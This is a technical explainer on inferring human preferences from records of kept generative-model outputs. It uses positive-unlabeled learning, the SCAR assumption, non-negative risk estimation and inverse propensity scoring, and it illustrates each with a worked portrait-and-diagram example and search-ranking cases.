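# Learning human preferences when feedback consists only of what people kept

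## What a record of kept outputs shows and what it leaves out

Implicit feedback is evidence of people's preferences that comes from their ordinary use of a product rather than from ratings they give on request. Search engines and recommender systems have long relied on it, mainly in the form of clicks. For generative models, which produce text, code or images in reply to a prompt, the nearest equivalent is keeping an output, such as by copying an answer into a document, accepting a suggested line of code, asking for a larger version of an image (upscaling), or posting the result online. A record of kept outputs holds only positive cases. People seldom mark the outputs they dislike, and they leave behind many that they like. The problem is to infer from this record which outputs people like, so that a developer can rank outputs or train a better model.

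### Explicit comparisons

Developers more often learn preferences from explicit comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such pairs the developer trains a reward model, which gives each output a score for how much people would like it, and then uses those scores to train the generative model. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry rule, a formula from 1952. If outputs a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), the probability that a person picks a is

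P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))] = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the pairs. Only differences count: adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on this kind of training, describes the rule as a useful approximation that worked early on and stuck.

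The Luce rule extends this to a choice among K candidates. The probability that a person picks candidate k is exp(r(k)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all K candidates. With two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. With four images scored 2, 1, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) use the rule in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* to describe people picking one of the four images offered by the image generator Midjourney. The probabilities add up to one, so the rule assumes that the person always picks something. It also ranks the candidates only against each other. As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chosen answer is better than the alternatives but may still be wrong.

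Records of what people kept accumulate without anyone having to ask for feedback. Comparisons, by contrast, are expensive; Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000. Asking users for ratings is cheaper, but few respond. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 1–3% of users giving a thumbs up or down, and *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of developers using a coding assistant, found explicit ratings in 0.6% of interactions.

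### From generation to a training set

Midjourney is a convenient case because people used it in public. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2023) uses 693,528 prompts gathered from one channel of Midjourney's Discord server over about five weeks in early 2023. The system returned a grid of four images for each prompt. A user satisfied with one could send a command to upscale it, and users did so for 25% of prompts. An image reaches a training set only after several stages, and other images drop out at each stage, often for reasons that have little to do with quality.

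Some outputs are never shown to anyone, so nobody can accept them. Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, predicts a programmer's next edit, but the editor displays the prediction only when the model's confidence is high enough. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, also describes a filter in GitHub's rival product Copilot. According to a 2022 analysis, Copilot showed no suggestion when the filter's score was below 15%.

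A response that was displayed may not have been read, either. Chang and colleagues tracked the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid workers as they asked language models questions. The workers focused mostly on the early part of a response. Some read up to a point and then reread what they had already seen, and others barely read the response. They had to judge every response before they could ask their next question, so people who don't have to judge responses may well read less.

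A user who likes an output still has to decide whether to keep it, and liking alone leaves no record. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two uses of a chatbot. Someone asking a factual question may copy a good answer into their notes, whereas someone having an open-ended conversation rarely copies anything, however much they enjoy it. *FakeInversion* (2024), a paper on detecting generated images, chose upscaled Midjourney images as "presumably of higher quality" because upscaling used up credits. That is a sensible guess about the images people paid to upscale, but it is no reason to think the rest were bad, since a user who liked two of the four images might still pay to enlarge only one.

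The meaning of "kept" also depends on the platform. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues track whether edits by Cursor's coding agent persist in the codebase, which is a stricter test than whether the programmer initially accepted them.

Finally, collectors may leave out some of the outputs that people kept. JourneyDB, a public dataset of Midjourney images, contains only upscaled ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues wanted to study English prompts, so they dropped those in other languages, along with those that contained reference images or had no text or no matching image. That left 169,620 prompts, about a quarter of what they had gathered. GitHub announced in March 2026 that from 24 April it would train its models on Copilot interactions, including outputs that users had accepted or modified. It excludes data from business and enterprise accounts and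 from individuals who opt out. If a company's programmers like different code from hobbyists, their preferences will be missing from that record.

An output can be missing from the record because the person disliked it, never looked at it, liked it but had no use for a copy, or kept it somewhere the collector did not look. Bekker and Davis (2020) make the general point in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* that an unlabeled item is either a true negative or a positive that was not labeled. They write about positive-unlabeled (PU) learning, which trains a classifier from some known positives and other items whose class is unknown.

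Developers sometimes count a missing record as a rejection, which is reasonable for some purposes. In a simplified version of Cursor's method, Tab earns a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user does not accept, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion has an expected reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds 25%. Cursor trained a new model with a more elaborate reward of this kind. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The reward suited Cursor's purpose because the company wanted users to accept suggestions and could measure whether they did. Treating the same log as evidence that users liked the suggestions is harder to justify.

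### Liking times keeping

The notation from here on follows PU learning. For an output x, with whatever the log records about it (the prompt, the type of content, the position on the screen):

- y(x) is the chance that a person likes x, meaning that they would judge it good if they looked at it;
- e(x), the propensity, is the chance that x enters the record as kept, given that the person likes it.

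The chance that the record shows x as kept is then

P(kept | x) = y(x) · e(x).

The propensity covers everything that must happen for a liked output to enter the record. The person has to see the output (exposure), act on it, and do so where the collector can observe it. Research on recommender systems often uses a narrower form of the formula. In *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019) write the chance of a click as the chance of exposure times the chance that the item is relevant to the user. This assumes that people click every relevant item they see, so the propensity is just the chance of exposure. A common model of clicks on search results makes the same assumption. The assumption is harder to accept for a chatbot, whose users read and appreciate many answers they never copy.

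The product formula's one substantive assumption is that people keep nothing they dislike. Without it, the right-hand side needs another term, (1 − y(x)) times the chance that a person keeps a disliked x. Don-Yehiya and colleagues report that some users upscale an image because it is so bad that it is funny, which makes this term nonzero, but they expect the effect to be small. Wang, Yang and colleagues, whose method also treats every copy as a sign of liking, list accidental clicks as a limitation.

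### A running example

Suppose a model produces 500 portraits and 500 diagrams. People like 200 of the portraits and 300 of the diagrams. They keep half of the portraits they like, perhaps to use as profile pictures. They keep only a fifth of the diagrams they like, because people often don't need a diagram again once they have understood it.

| | Portraits | Diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 500 | 500 |
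| Liked | 200 | 300 |
| Chance of liking, y(x) | 40% | 60% |
| Propensity, e(x) | 50% | 20% |
| Kept | 100 | 60 |
| Kept as a share of generated | 20% | 12% |

People prefer diagrams to portraits, by 60% to 40%, but someone who sees only the last two rows will conclude that they prefer portraits, by 20% to 12%. The order is reversed because a liked portrait is two and a half times as likely to enter the record as a liked diagram, while people like diagrams only one and a half times as often as portraits. The order comes out wrong whenever the propensity for portraits is more than one and a half times that for diagrams.

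More data would not fix this, because with a million images the keeping rates would still be 20% and 12%, only measured more precisely. A better classifier would not fix it either, because a model that perfectly learned to predict which images people keep would still score portraits at 0.20 and diagrams at 0.12. The assumption about disliked items can also fail here undetected. If people also kept 5% of the images they disliked, the record would hold 115 portraits and 70 diagrams, and nobody could tell which 25 were kept by accident or as a joke.

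### Three kinds of data

How far anyone can get also depends on what accompanies the kept items.

**Some platform logs include unkept outputs.** Cursor has data of this kind, from a feature that handles over 400 million requests a day. Bekker and Davis call this the single-training-set scenario, because kept and unkept items come from one sample. The share of each kind of output that people keep gives a direct estimate of y(x) · e(x). In the example, this is 20% for portraits and 12% for diagrams. The unkept items are a poor stand-in for disliked ones, because people like 340 of the 840 unkept images (about 40%) and 240 of the 440 unkept diagrams (more than half).

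Comparing kept outputs with a separate pool of ordinary outputs gives relative keeping rates. Bekker and Davis call this the case-control scenario. For example, a researcher might take upscaled images from a public gallery as the kept outputs, then generate a fresh batch from the same model and prompts as the pool. If portraits make up 62.5% of the kept images and 50% of the pool, and diagrams make up the rest of each, people keep portraits 5/3 times as often as diagrams. The comparison can't give the absolute rates, because keeping 20% of portraits and 12% of diagrams would produce the same two samples as keeping 10% and 6%. If the fresh batch comes from a newer model or different prompts, the ratio also mixes people's behaviour with the change in what the model produces.

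An ordinary pool and the leftovers of a log look alike in a data file, but they contain different shares of liked images. In the example this share, which PU researchers call the class prior, is 50% in an ordinary pool and 40% among the leftovers, because the kept images have been removed. In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the leftover share as (1 − c)π/(1 − cπ), where π is the class prior in an ordinary pool (here 0.5) and c is the share of liked items that people keep (here 160/500, or 0.32). They found that algorithms designed for an ordinary pool lose a good deal of accuracy on leftovers unless someone adjusts them. Returning the 160 kept images to the other 840 restores an ordinary pool, but only someone who holds the full log can do this.

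Anyone who trains on JourneyDB, or on generated images from the web without knowing what else the models produced, has only the kept outputs. If those are 100 portraits and 60 diagrams, a developer can't determine even the relative keeping rates from them. The same 160 images could come from 1,000 portraits kept at 10% and 200 diagrams kept at 30%, in which case people would be keeping diagrams three times as often. The developer can still train a new model to imitate the kept set, but estimating keeping rates, let alone liking, requires outside information about what people could have kept.

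### Five views

Researchers disagree about what to do with such records. Some assume that kept items are a fair sample of liked ones, an assumption known as selected completely at random (SCAR), so they trust keeping rates to rank items by preference. Others hold that a platform can measure how likely people were to see each item and weight each kept item by one over that probability, a method called inverse propensity scoring (IPS). Others propose estimating both preference and the chance of keeping a liked item from the same log. Sceptics answer that the log cannot separate the two, since a keeping rate of 20% could mean that people like 40% of items and keep half of those, or that they like 25% and keep 80% of those. They argue that developers must collect further evidence. Still others think a developer can skip estimating preference and train the next model directly on what people kept.

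## The view that kept items are a fair sample of liked items

The simplest assumption about a record of kept outputs is that people keep a random selection of what they like. They may keep very little of it, and for trivial reasons such as being in a hurry, as long as those reasons have nothing to do with the output itself. Every liked output then has the same propensity, e(x) = c, where c is the share of liked items that people keep. Under this assumption, called SCAR, the kept items have the same make-up as the liked ones. If 40% of the images people like are portraits, about 40% of the images they keep are portraits.

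SCAR is false in the running example, where people keep half of the portraits they like but only a fifth of the diagrams. To show what the assumption offers when it is true, the next few subsections use a SCAR version of the example, in which people keep 32% of the images they like in each category. They keep 64 of the 200 liked portraits and 96 of the 300 liked diagrams, so the total is still 160 images. The keeping rates are 12.8% for portraits and 19.2% for diagrams.

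### Ranking by the chance of keeping

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, start from a method that looks naive. They train an ordinary classifier to tell kept items from unkept ones, as if every unkept item were a negative. With enough data and a suitable model, its output approaches k(x), the probability that people keep x. The product formula and SCAR then give

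k(x) = y(x) · e(x) = c · y(x), so y(x) = k(x)/c.

The classifier's output is therefore the chance of liking times a constant, c. Dividing by c doesn't change the order, so a developer who only wants to rank outputs can use the classifier without knowing c. In the SCAR version, the classifier gives 19.2% for diagrams and 12.8% for portraits, and people do like diagrams more often than portraits.

A developer who needs actual probabilities has to divide k(x) by c, which here gives 40% for portraits and 60% for diagrams. To predict whether people are more likely than not to like an output, the developer can compare k(x) with c/2 instead of one half. In the example this threshold is 16%, which falls between the values of k(x) for the two categories.

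Elkan and Noto also give a way to reuse the unkept items. Under SCAR, the chance that a person likes an item that they did not keep is

w(x) = [(1 − c)/c] · [k(x)/(1 − k(x))].

For diagrams this is about 50%, which matches the count of 204 liked diagrams among the 404 unkept ones. The developer puts each unkept item into the training data twice, once as a positive with weight w(x) and once as a negative with weight 1 − w(x), then trains any classifier that accepts weights.

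They tested both methods on protein records. The positives were 2,453 records from a specialised database, and the unlabeled pool was 4,906 records from a general one, in which earlier manual work had found 348 more positives. Both methods did better than the best earlier one, a support vector machine that penalises mistakes on positives and unlabeled items differently.

The rescaling works only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that people keep about 20% of the items it gives a 20% chance of being kept. Many classifiers need an extra correction step to achieve this. Checking the final probabilities of liking is harder because the usual check requires true labels. *Estimating Expected Calibration Error for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* presents the first estimator of calibration error that needs only positive and unlabeled data.

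### Measuring error without disliked examples

A second line of work trains the classifier for liking directly. Its basis is a formula by du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama for the average error of a classifier, known as its risk, that needs no disliked examples. Suppose a classifier predicts whether people will like each item, and a loss function measures how bad each prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Write L⁺ for the average loss when "liked" is taken as the right answer, and L⁻ for the average loss when "disliked" is. With π as the class prior, the risk is

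R = π · L⁺(liked items) + (1 − π) · L⁻(disliked items).

The log contains no sample of disliked items, so nobody can compute the last term directly. But the full set of outputs is a mixture of liked and disliked ones, so

L⁻(all items) = π · L⁻(liked items) + (1 − π) · L⁻(disliked items).

Solving this for the missing term and substituting it into the first formula gives

R = π · L⁺(liked items) + L⁻(all items) − π · L⁻(liked items).

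The first term measures the liked items that the classifier misses. The second treats every item as disliked, so it counts every prediction of "liked" as a mistake. Some of those predictions are correct, and the third term subtracts them. Under SCAR the kept items can stand in for the liked ones, so a developer who knows π can estimate all three terms.

A classifier that predicts that people like every diagram and no portrait is wrong about 200 liked portraits and 200 disliked diagrams, so its true risk is 40%. In the SCAR version, portraits make up 40% of the kept items, so the first term is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Diagrams make up half of all items, so the second term is 0.5. They make up 60% of the kept items, so the third term is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The estimate is 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.4, which matches the true risk and requires no examples labeled as disliked.

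This estimator is unbiased: across repeated samples its average equals the true risk. It can even be better to have a large unlabeled pool than a few real negatives. According to a theoretical comparison that Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) summarise in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, PU learning has the tighter error bound when

π/√n₊ + 1/√nᵤ < (1 − π)/√n₋,

where n₊, nᵤ and n₋ are the numbers of positives, unlabeled items and negatives. If people like half of all outputs and the pool is very large, the condition holds whenever the developer would otherwise have fewer negatives than positives. This is a strong argument for platform logs, where unkept outputs are plentiful and explicit rejections are scarce. The comparison assumes SCAR and a model that is not too flexible.

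### Why flexible models drive the estimate below zero

The second and third terms together estimate (1 − π) · L⁻(disliked items). This quantity can't be negative, but its estimate can, because the estimate is a difference between averages over two finite samples. A large neural network can make it negative by memorising the kept items. Suppose the network learns to predict "liked" for exactly those items and "disliked" for everything in a separate pool. The first term is then 0, the second is 0, and the third is −0.5, so the estimated risk is −50%, even though the network would miss every liked image in new data. With a loss that has no upper limit, such as the logistic loss, the network can keep lowering the estimate by raising its scores for the memorised items.

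Kiryo and colleagues trained a network to separate even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. The training risk fell below zero. The risk on new digits was low at first but ended higher than that of an ordinary classifier trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits.

Their remedy is to replace the difference with zero whenever it is negative:

R̃ = π · L⁺(kept items) + max{0, L⁻(all items) − π · L⁻(kept items)}.

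This formula alone would still give the memorising network a perfect score of 0; it only removes the benefit of pushing the difference further down. The training procedure also processes the data in small batches, and when the difference for a batch is below a set tolerance, it adjusts the network to raise the difference again. In the digit experiment, this non-negative method ended with the lowest risk on new data.

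The method has a small upward bias because it replaces estimates below zero with zero but leaves high ones unchanged. Kiryo and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks exponentially as the samples grow, provided the classifier's true error on negatives is above zero. On four standard datasets with 1,000 labeled positives each, the unbiased method overfitted but the non-negative one did not. On three of the four, the non-negative method also beat ordinary classifiers trained with a few hundred true negatives. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) builds on this work with a non-negative estimator for data in which one class is much larger than the other.

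### One log or a separate sample of positives

The second term needs an average over an ordinary pool of outputs, but the leftovers of a single log are not an ordinary pool. Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk (2023) show in *Single-sample Versus Case-control Sampling Scheme for Positive Unlabeled Data* that the only change needed to correct for this is to compute L⁻ over the whole log, including kept items. Wang and colleagues, who benchmarked PU algorithms, derive an equivalent correction that reweights the leftovers.

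Using only the leftovers makes the risk estimate too low. In the SCAR version, diagrams make up 404 of the 840 leftovers, or 48.1%, so the estimated risk of the diagram classifier is 38.1% instead of 40%. If people kept 90% of what they liked, the estimate would fall to 31.8%, and the part of it from disliked items would fall from 20% to about 12%. That part would then drop below zero more often in small batches, and the non-negative method would wrongly cut it off. The opposite mistake, adding a separate sample of positives to a pool that is already ordinary, makes the estimate too high.

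Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk found the largest differences when people had labeled at least half of the positives. For outputs that people rarely keep, the mistake may have little effect, but it is easy to avoid.

Choosing between trained models is similarly difficult because no items are labeled as disliked to test them on. Wang and colleagues point out that many papers on PU algorithms used labeled negatives for this purpose without making it clear. They recommend computing how often a model scores a kept item above an unkept one. Under SCAR, the model that does best on this measure in expectation also does best at scoring liked items above disliked ones. In their benchmark, no algorithm was best on every dataset and measure, and some early, simple methods performed well.

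### How many outputs people like

Ranking under SCAR doesn't require the class prior π, but computing probabilities or the risk does. In a single log, the overall keeping rate is c · π, so knowing either c or π is enough to calculate the other. The rate in the example is 16%, which many pairs of c and π would produce.

The rates for each category narrow the range but don't settle the matter. Since nobody can like more than 100% of any category, c must be at least as high as the highest keeping rate. In the SCAR version that rate is 19.2%, so π could be anywhere from 16%, if people keep everything they like, to 83%, if they like every diagram. All these possibilities predict exactly the same log. Bekker and Davis list four assumptions that make the class prior identifiable, from the strongest to the weakest:

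- **No overlap between classes.** People either certainly like an item or certainly dislike it, given its features.
- **A positive region.** Some part of the data, defined by particular features, contains only liked items.
- **A positive function.** Some part of the data contains only liked items, but any function of the features may define it.
- **Irreducibility.** The distribution of disliked items is not itself a mixture that contains the distribution of liked ones.

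Each assumption leads to a way to estimate c. If liked and disliked items don't overlap, k(x) equals c for every liked item and 0 for every disliked one, so Elkan and Noto average the classifier's output over held-out kept items. In a synthetic test with little overlap, 20 such items gave an estimate of 0.193 for a true value of 0.2. If some region contains only liked items but others are mixed, k(x) reaches its maximum, c, in that region, so the classifier's highest output is an estimate of c. This estimate depends on very few items, and one badly scored item can distort it. Another method, partial matching, scales the distribution of kept items until it fits the distribution of all items as closely as possible. It overestimates the class prior when the classes overlap, and later versions add penalties to reduce this error.

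These assumptions suit a protein that either has a function or does not, but they suit matters of taste less well because people disagree about the same image. If a developer knows only whether an image is a portrait or a diagram, the example has no category in which people like every image. Averaging over the kept items in the SCAR version gives 0.17 instead of 0.32, which implies that people like 115% of the diagrams. Using the maximum gives 0.192, which implies that they like all of them. Both estimates are wrong even though SCAR holds. More detailed features might identify some images that nearly everyone likes, but the developer would have to assume that such images exist, with no way to confirm it from the log.

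How much a wrong class prior matters depends on the method. Kiryo and colleagues tested theirs with values from 20% too low to 20% too high, and the values that were too low generally did more harm. On one image dataset, the best result came from a value 20% too high, apparently because it counteracted overfitting. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) presents a method that needs no class prior and includes a proof that accuracy stays close to the ideal when the kept items differ only slightly from a fair sample.

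### SCAR in the running example

Suppose that a developer in the original example assumes SCAR and somehow learns the correct average propensity, 0.32, perhaps from a survey. Dividing the keeping rates by it gives these results:

| | Portraits | Diagrams | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping rate | 20% | 12% | 16% |
| Estimated chance of liking | 62.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| True chance of liking | 40% | 60% | 50% |

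The developer would conclude that people like 312.5 portraits and 187.5 diagrams, which wrongly ranks portraits above diagrams. The two estimates still add up to the correct total of 500, so a survey that measured only how many images people like overall would confirm the estimate.

The unbiased risk fails in the same way. It gives 62.5% for the classifier that predicts "liked" for diagrams only, whose true risk is 40%, and 37.5% for the classifier that predicts "liked" for portraits only, whose true risk is 60%. Training would therefore select the portrait classifier, which is worse. The non-negative version would not help, since no value here is below zero. The proof about small departures from SCAR does not apply either, because it requires each type of image to be about as common among kept images as among liked ones. Portraits are 1.56 times as common among kept images, and diagrams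 0.63 times as common.

### Weaker assumptions that preserve the order

Ranking items correctly requires a weaker assumption than SCAR. In *Instance-Dependent PU Learning by Bayesian Optimal Relabeling*, He, Liu and colleagues (2018) assume that the more clearly positive an item is, the more likely it is to receive a label. They measure this clarity by the probabilistic gap, which is the chance that an item is positive minus the chance that it is negative. In the notation used here, the gap is 2y(x) − 1, so the assumption is that e(x) rises with y(x). The keeping rate, which is the product of e(x) and y(x), then also rises with y(x), so ranking by it gives the right order.

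The scale is still wrong, because people keep a smaller share of moderately appealing items. He and colleagues leave the scale uncorrected and instead assign confident labels to unlabeled items whose keeping rate is far enough from the boundary between classes. They then train on the enlarged set, using weights that compensate for the items left out.

The assumption is plausible when people keep items mainly because they like them strongly. Bekker and Davis give the example of advertisements, which people click more often the more they are interested. The assumption fails when people keep items mainly to use them. In the running example, people like diagrams more often than portraits but have less need to keep the diagrams.

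Kato, Teshima and Honda (2019), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias*, also reject SCAR, which they call unrealistic in many cases because it ignores selection bias in labeling. They instead assume only invariance of order, meaning that an item more likely to be positive is also more likely to be labeled. Their algorithm learns a score that preserves this order, then sets a threshold on the score to classify items.

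Invariance of order permits some cases that the probabilistic gap does not. If people kept 50% of the portraits they liked and 40% of the diagrams they liked, the propensity would fall as liking rose, but the keeping rates would be 20% and 24%, still in the right order. With the actual propensities of 50% and 20%, the order reverses and the assumption fails. Invariance of order nearly restates what the developer hopes is true, that keeping rates rank items correctly, so the developer needs to support it with knowledge of why people keep things.

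In *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues (2025) propose an assumption that is more general than several common ones. Their method adjusts the classification threshold without estimating each item's propensity, and it was faster and more accurate than existing methods in their experiments.

Other methods depend on keeping rates less obviously. *Document Set Expansion with Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding documents on a topic, given a few that experts already know. Experts' choices reflect what they happen to know, so Zhang and colleagues present their method as free of SCAR. The method ranks a document by how common its features are among the labeled documents compared with all documents. But this ratio is the keeping rate divided by a constant. In the running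 example it is 1.25 for portraits and 0.75 for diagrams, so the method would rank portraits first. It beat the non-negative method in tests on medical papers, but those results don't show that it works with biased labeling. In the COVID-19 test, for instance, Zhang and colleagues drew the labeled documents at random from the known positives, which makes SCAR true.

### Testing SCAR

Knowing whether SCAR holds would help in choosing a method. When it does hold, methods that allow the propensity to vary can be less accurate as well as slower. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, compared a method that assumes SCAR with one that lets the propensity vary, using seven datasets where SCAR was true. The method that assumes SCAR was more accurate on four and tied on one. On a sample of 5,000 photographs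 from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, it scored 81% against the other method's 72% and took about a fifth of the time.

They also propose a statistical test. Under SCAR, kept items should look like a random draw from the liked ones, so the test has to reconstruct the liked set:

1. Take the class prior as known and calculate how many liked items people did not keep.
2. Train a classifier for keeping, and add that number of the highest-scoring unkept items to the kept ones.
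3. Measure how far the kept items differ from this reconstructed set.
4. Draw random samples from the reconstructed set, at the same keeping rate, and measure how far each of them differs from it.
5. Reject SCAR if the real difference is larger than at least 95% of the random ones.

Teisseyre and colleagues tried several measures of difference and recommend one based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares distributions one feature at a time. It kept false alarms within the 5% limit on all seven datasets. When they violated SCAR by making the propensity depend strongly on a single feature, the test detected the violation every time on a dataset of banknotes but only 57% of the time on CIFAR-10. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that SCAR holds. Overestimating the class prior often pushed false alarms above the limit.

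A rejection can mislead too, because step 2 assumes that the highest-scoring unkept items are the liked ones. Ranking items by their chance of being kept is right under SCAR, but even then the top items are all liked only if the classes are well separated. In the SCAR version of the running example, the test would add 340 diagrams to the 160 kept images. Portraits would make up 13% of the reconstructed set but 40% of the kept images, so the test would reject SCAR even though it is true. In the original example, the test would add 340 portraits and correctly reject SCAR, but the rejection would rest on the same faulty assumption about the top-scoring items.

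No refinement of the procedure can fully solve this. The original log, with keeping rates of 20% and 12%, is exactly what SCAR predicts if people like 62.5% of portraits and 37.5% of diagrams. Even with the correct class prior, the log doesn't contradict SCAR, because a contradiction appears only when some category has a keeping rate above c. A developer who knew that people liked 90% of all images, for example, could reject SCAR, because c would be about 0.18 and the 20% keeping rate for portraits would exceed it. Any test that rejects SCAR without such a contradiction relies on a further assumption about which unkept items people like.

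### In-context PU learning

The methods described so far require training a new classifier for each dataset. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, train one small model that handles new datasets without further training. It is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, with about 1.2 million parameters. It takes a table of labeled positives and unlabeled items and estimates the chance that each unlabeled item is positive.

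Liu and colleagues trained it entirely on synthetic datasets, where they knew every item's true class. For each dataset, they generated items with a randomly constructed network, hid the classes of the unlabeled items, and trained the model to recover them. The model's prediction for one unlabeled item can depend on the others, because the makeup of the whole pool helps show which items are positive.

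On 20 tasks made from real datasets, the model scored a random positive above a random negative 88% of the time on average, against 84% for the best of four existing methods. Its average accuracy was 80%, against 79% for the next best. On the F1 score, which combines how many positives a model finds with how often its positive predictions are right, it matched the best of the others. The model doesn't output an estimate of the class prior. Liu and colleagues trained it only on tables with at most 20 features and a few hundred positives, so a record of images or long texts would first need heavy compression.

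The model still assumes SCAR. Liu and colleagues state that their synthetic data have the assumption built in and that the model will go wrong when labeling depends on the item's features. The 20 test tasks also use randomly chosen positives, so the results don't show how the model would handle the running example. Liu and colleagues suggest adding uneven labeling to the synthetic data in future. A model trained that way would still depend on its designers correctly guessing which kinds of unevenness occur in real records.

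## The view that measured exposure can be divided out

Search engine developers have a clear reason to doubt SCAR, because people look at the top results far more than at lower ones. But the search engine records where it put each result, and developers can measure how much position matters. The propensities don't have to be equal as long as developers know what they are.

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) estimates 100/0.5 = 200 liked portraits from the 100 kept in the running example, and 60/0.2 = 300 liked diagrams from the 60 kept. Both estimates match the true numbers, so diagrams now correctly rank above portraits. The arithmetic is easy once the propensities are known, but measuring them is hard.

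### The position-based model

Researchers have developed this approach furthest for clicks on search results, under the name of unbiased learning-to-rank. Most of the work starts from the position-based model, in which a user clicks a result if they examine it and find it relevant. For a query q and a result d at position k,

P(click | q, d, k) = p_k · rel(q, d),

where p_k is the chance that a user examines position k, and rel(q, d) is 1 if the user would find d relevant and 0 if not. This is the earlier product formula, with a click as the act of keeping and p_k as the propensity. If users examine the fourth position in 25% of searches, a relevant result there gets a click 25% of the time and an irrelevant one never does. The model also assumes that examination depends only on position.

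### Why the weighted estimate is right on average

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, showed how to use old clicks to judge a new ranker that no user has seen. They measure a ranker's loss by adding up the positions it gives to the relevant results, so a lower total is better:

Loss = Σ rank(d) · rel(d), summed over all results d.

The developer doesn't know which results are relevant, only which ones users clicked. The IPS estimate is

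Estimated loss = Σ rank(d) / p(d), summed over clicked results only.

Here rank(d) is the position that the new ranker gives to d, and p(d) is the chance that the user examined d where the old ranker had put it. The proof that this estimate is unbiased takes four steps:

1. Let o(d) be 1 if the user examined d and 0 if not. A click happens only when o(d) and rel(d) are both 1, so the estimate equals the sum of o(d) · rel(d) · rank(d) / p(d) over all results. Unclicked results add zero.
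2. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so each result can be handled separately.
3. For a given search, only o(d) varies by chance, and its average is p(d).
4. The p(d) above the line cancels the p(d) below it, which leaves rank(d) · rel(d) for each result. The total is the true loss.

Suppose a query has two relevant results, A and B. The old ranker put A first, where users always look, and B fourth, where they look a quarter of the time. One new ranker keeps A first and moves B down to sixth. Another puts B second and A third.

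| | A first, B sixth | B second, A third |
|---|---|---|
| True loss | 7 | 5 |
| Average loss if every click counts as 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| IPS estimate when users click both (1 search in 4) | 25 | 11 |
| IPS estimate when users click only A (3 in 4) | 1 | 3 |
| Average IPS estimate | 7 | 5 |

Counting every click equally favours the worse ranker because that ranker agrees with the old one. The IPS average is right for both rankers, although no single search gives the right answer. Each search gives an estimate of either 25 or 1 for the first ranker, so the average takes many searches to settle.

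The estimate requires propensities only for the clicked results and no examples that users rejected, so the developer never has to decide whether an unclicked result was irrelevant or overlooked. The unbiased risk in the previous section also avoided labeled negatives, but it required the class prior. This estimate doesn't require the prior because its loss counts only the positions of relevant results.

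### What the proof requires

Step 4 divides by p(d), so every relevant result must have some chance of being examined, which is called the positivity condition. If users never see a result, it has no clicks to weight more heavily. Irrelevant results don't have to meet the condition.

The propensities must also depend only on information in the log. Suppose half the users search on phones and examine the fourth result 10% of the time, while the others use computers and examine it 40% of the time. If the log doesn't record the device, the developer will use the average, 25%. If phone users prefer short articles and computer users prefer long ones, the estimate will count each relevant short article in fourth place as 0.4 of an article and each long one as 1.6.

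Errors in users' clicks do less harm. Joachims and colleagues consider users who click only a share ε₊ of the relevant results they examine and a smaller share ε₋ of the irrelevant ones. The expected difference between two rankers' estimates is then (ε₊ − ε₋) times the true difference, so the better ranker still has the better expected estimate. The mistaken clicks add the same expected amount to both estimates, because both rankers arrange the same results in the same set of positions.

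This result matters for generated outputs because people don't keep everything they like. The order is unaffected only if people keep the same share of the good outputs they see for every kind of output. A developer who corrects only for exposure therefore still assumes SCAR for everything that happens after a person sees an output.

### Measuring propensities with swaps

Click rates alone can't show how often people examine each position, because a good ranker also puts less relevant results further down. Joachims and colleagues solve this by randomly swapping the top result with the one at position k in a small share of searches. Because the placement is random, any difference in a result's click rate between the two positions comes from the position.

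For example, suppose the engine leaves the top result in place in 10,000 searches and moves it to fourth in another 10,000. Users click it 3,000 times in first place and 900 times in fourth. If R is the share of these results that are relevant, then

p₁ · R = 0.30 and p₄ · R = 0.09, so p₄/p₁ = 0.09/0.30 = 0.3.

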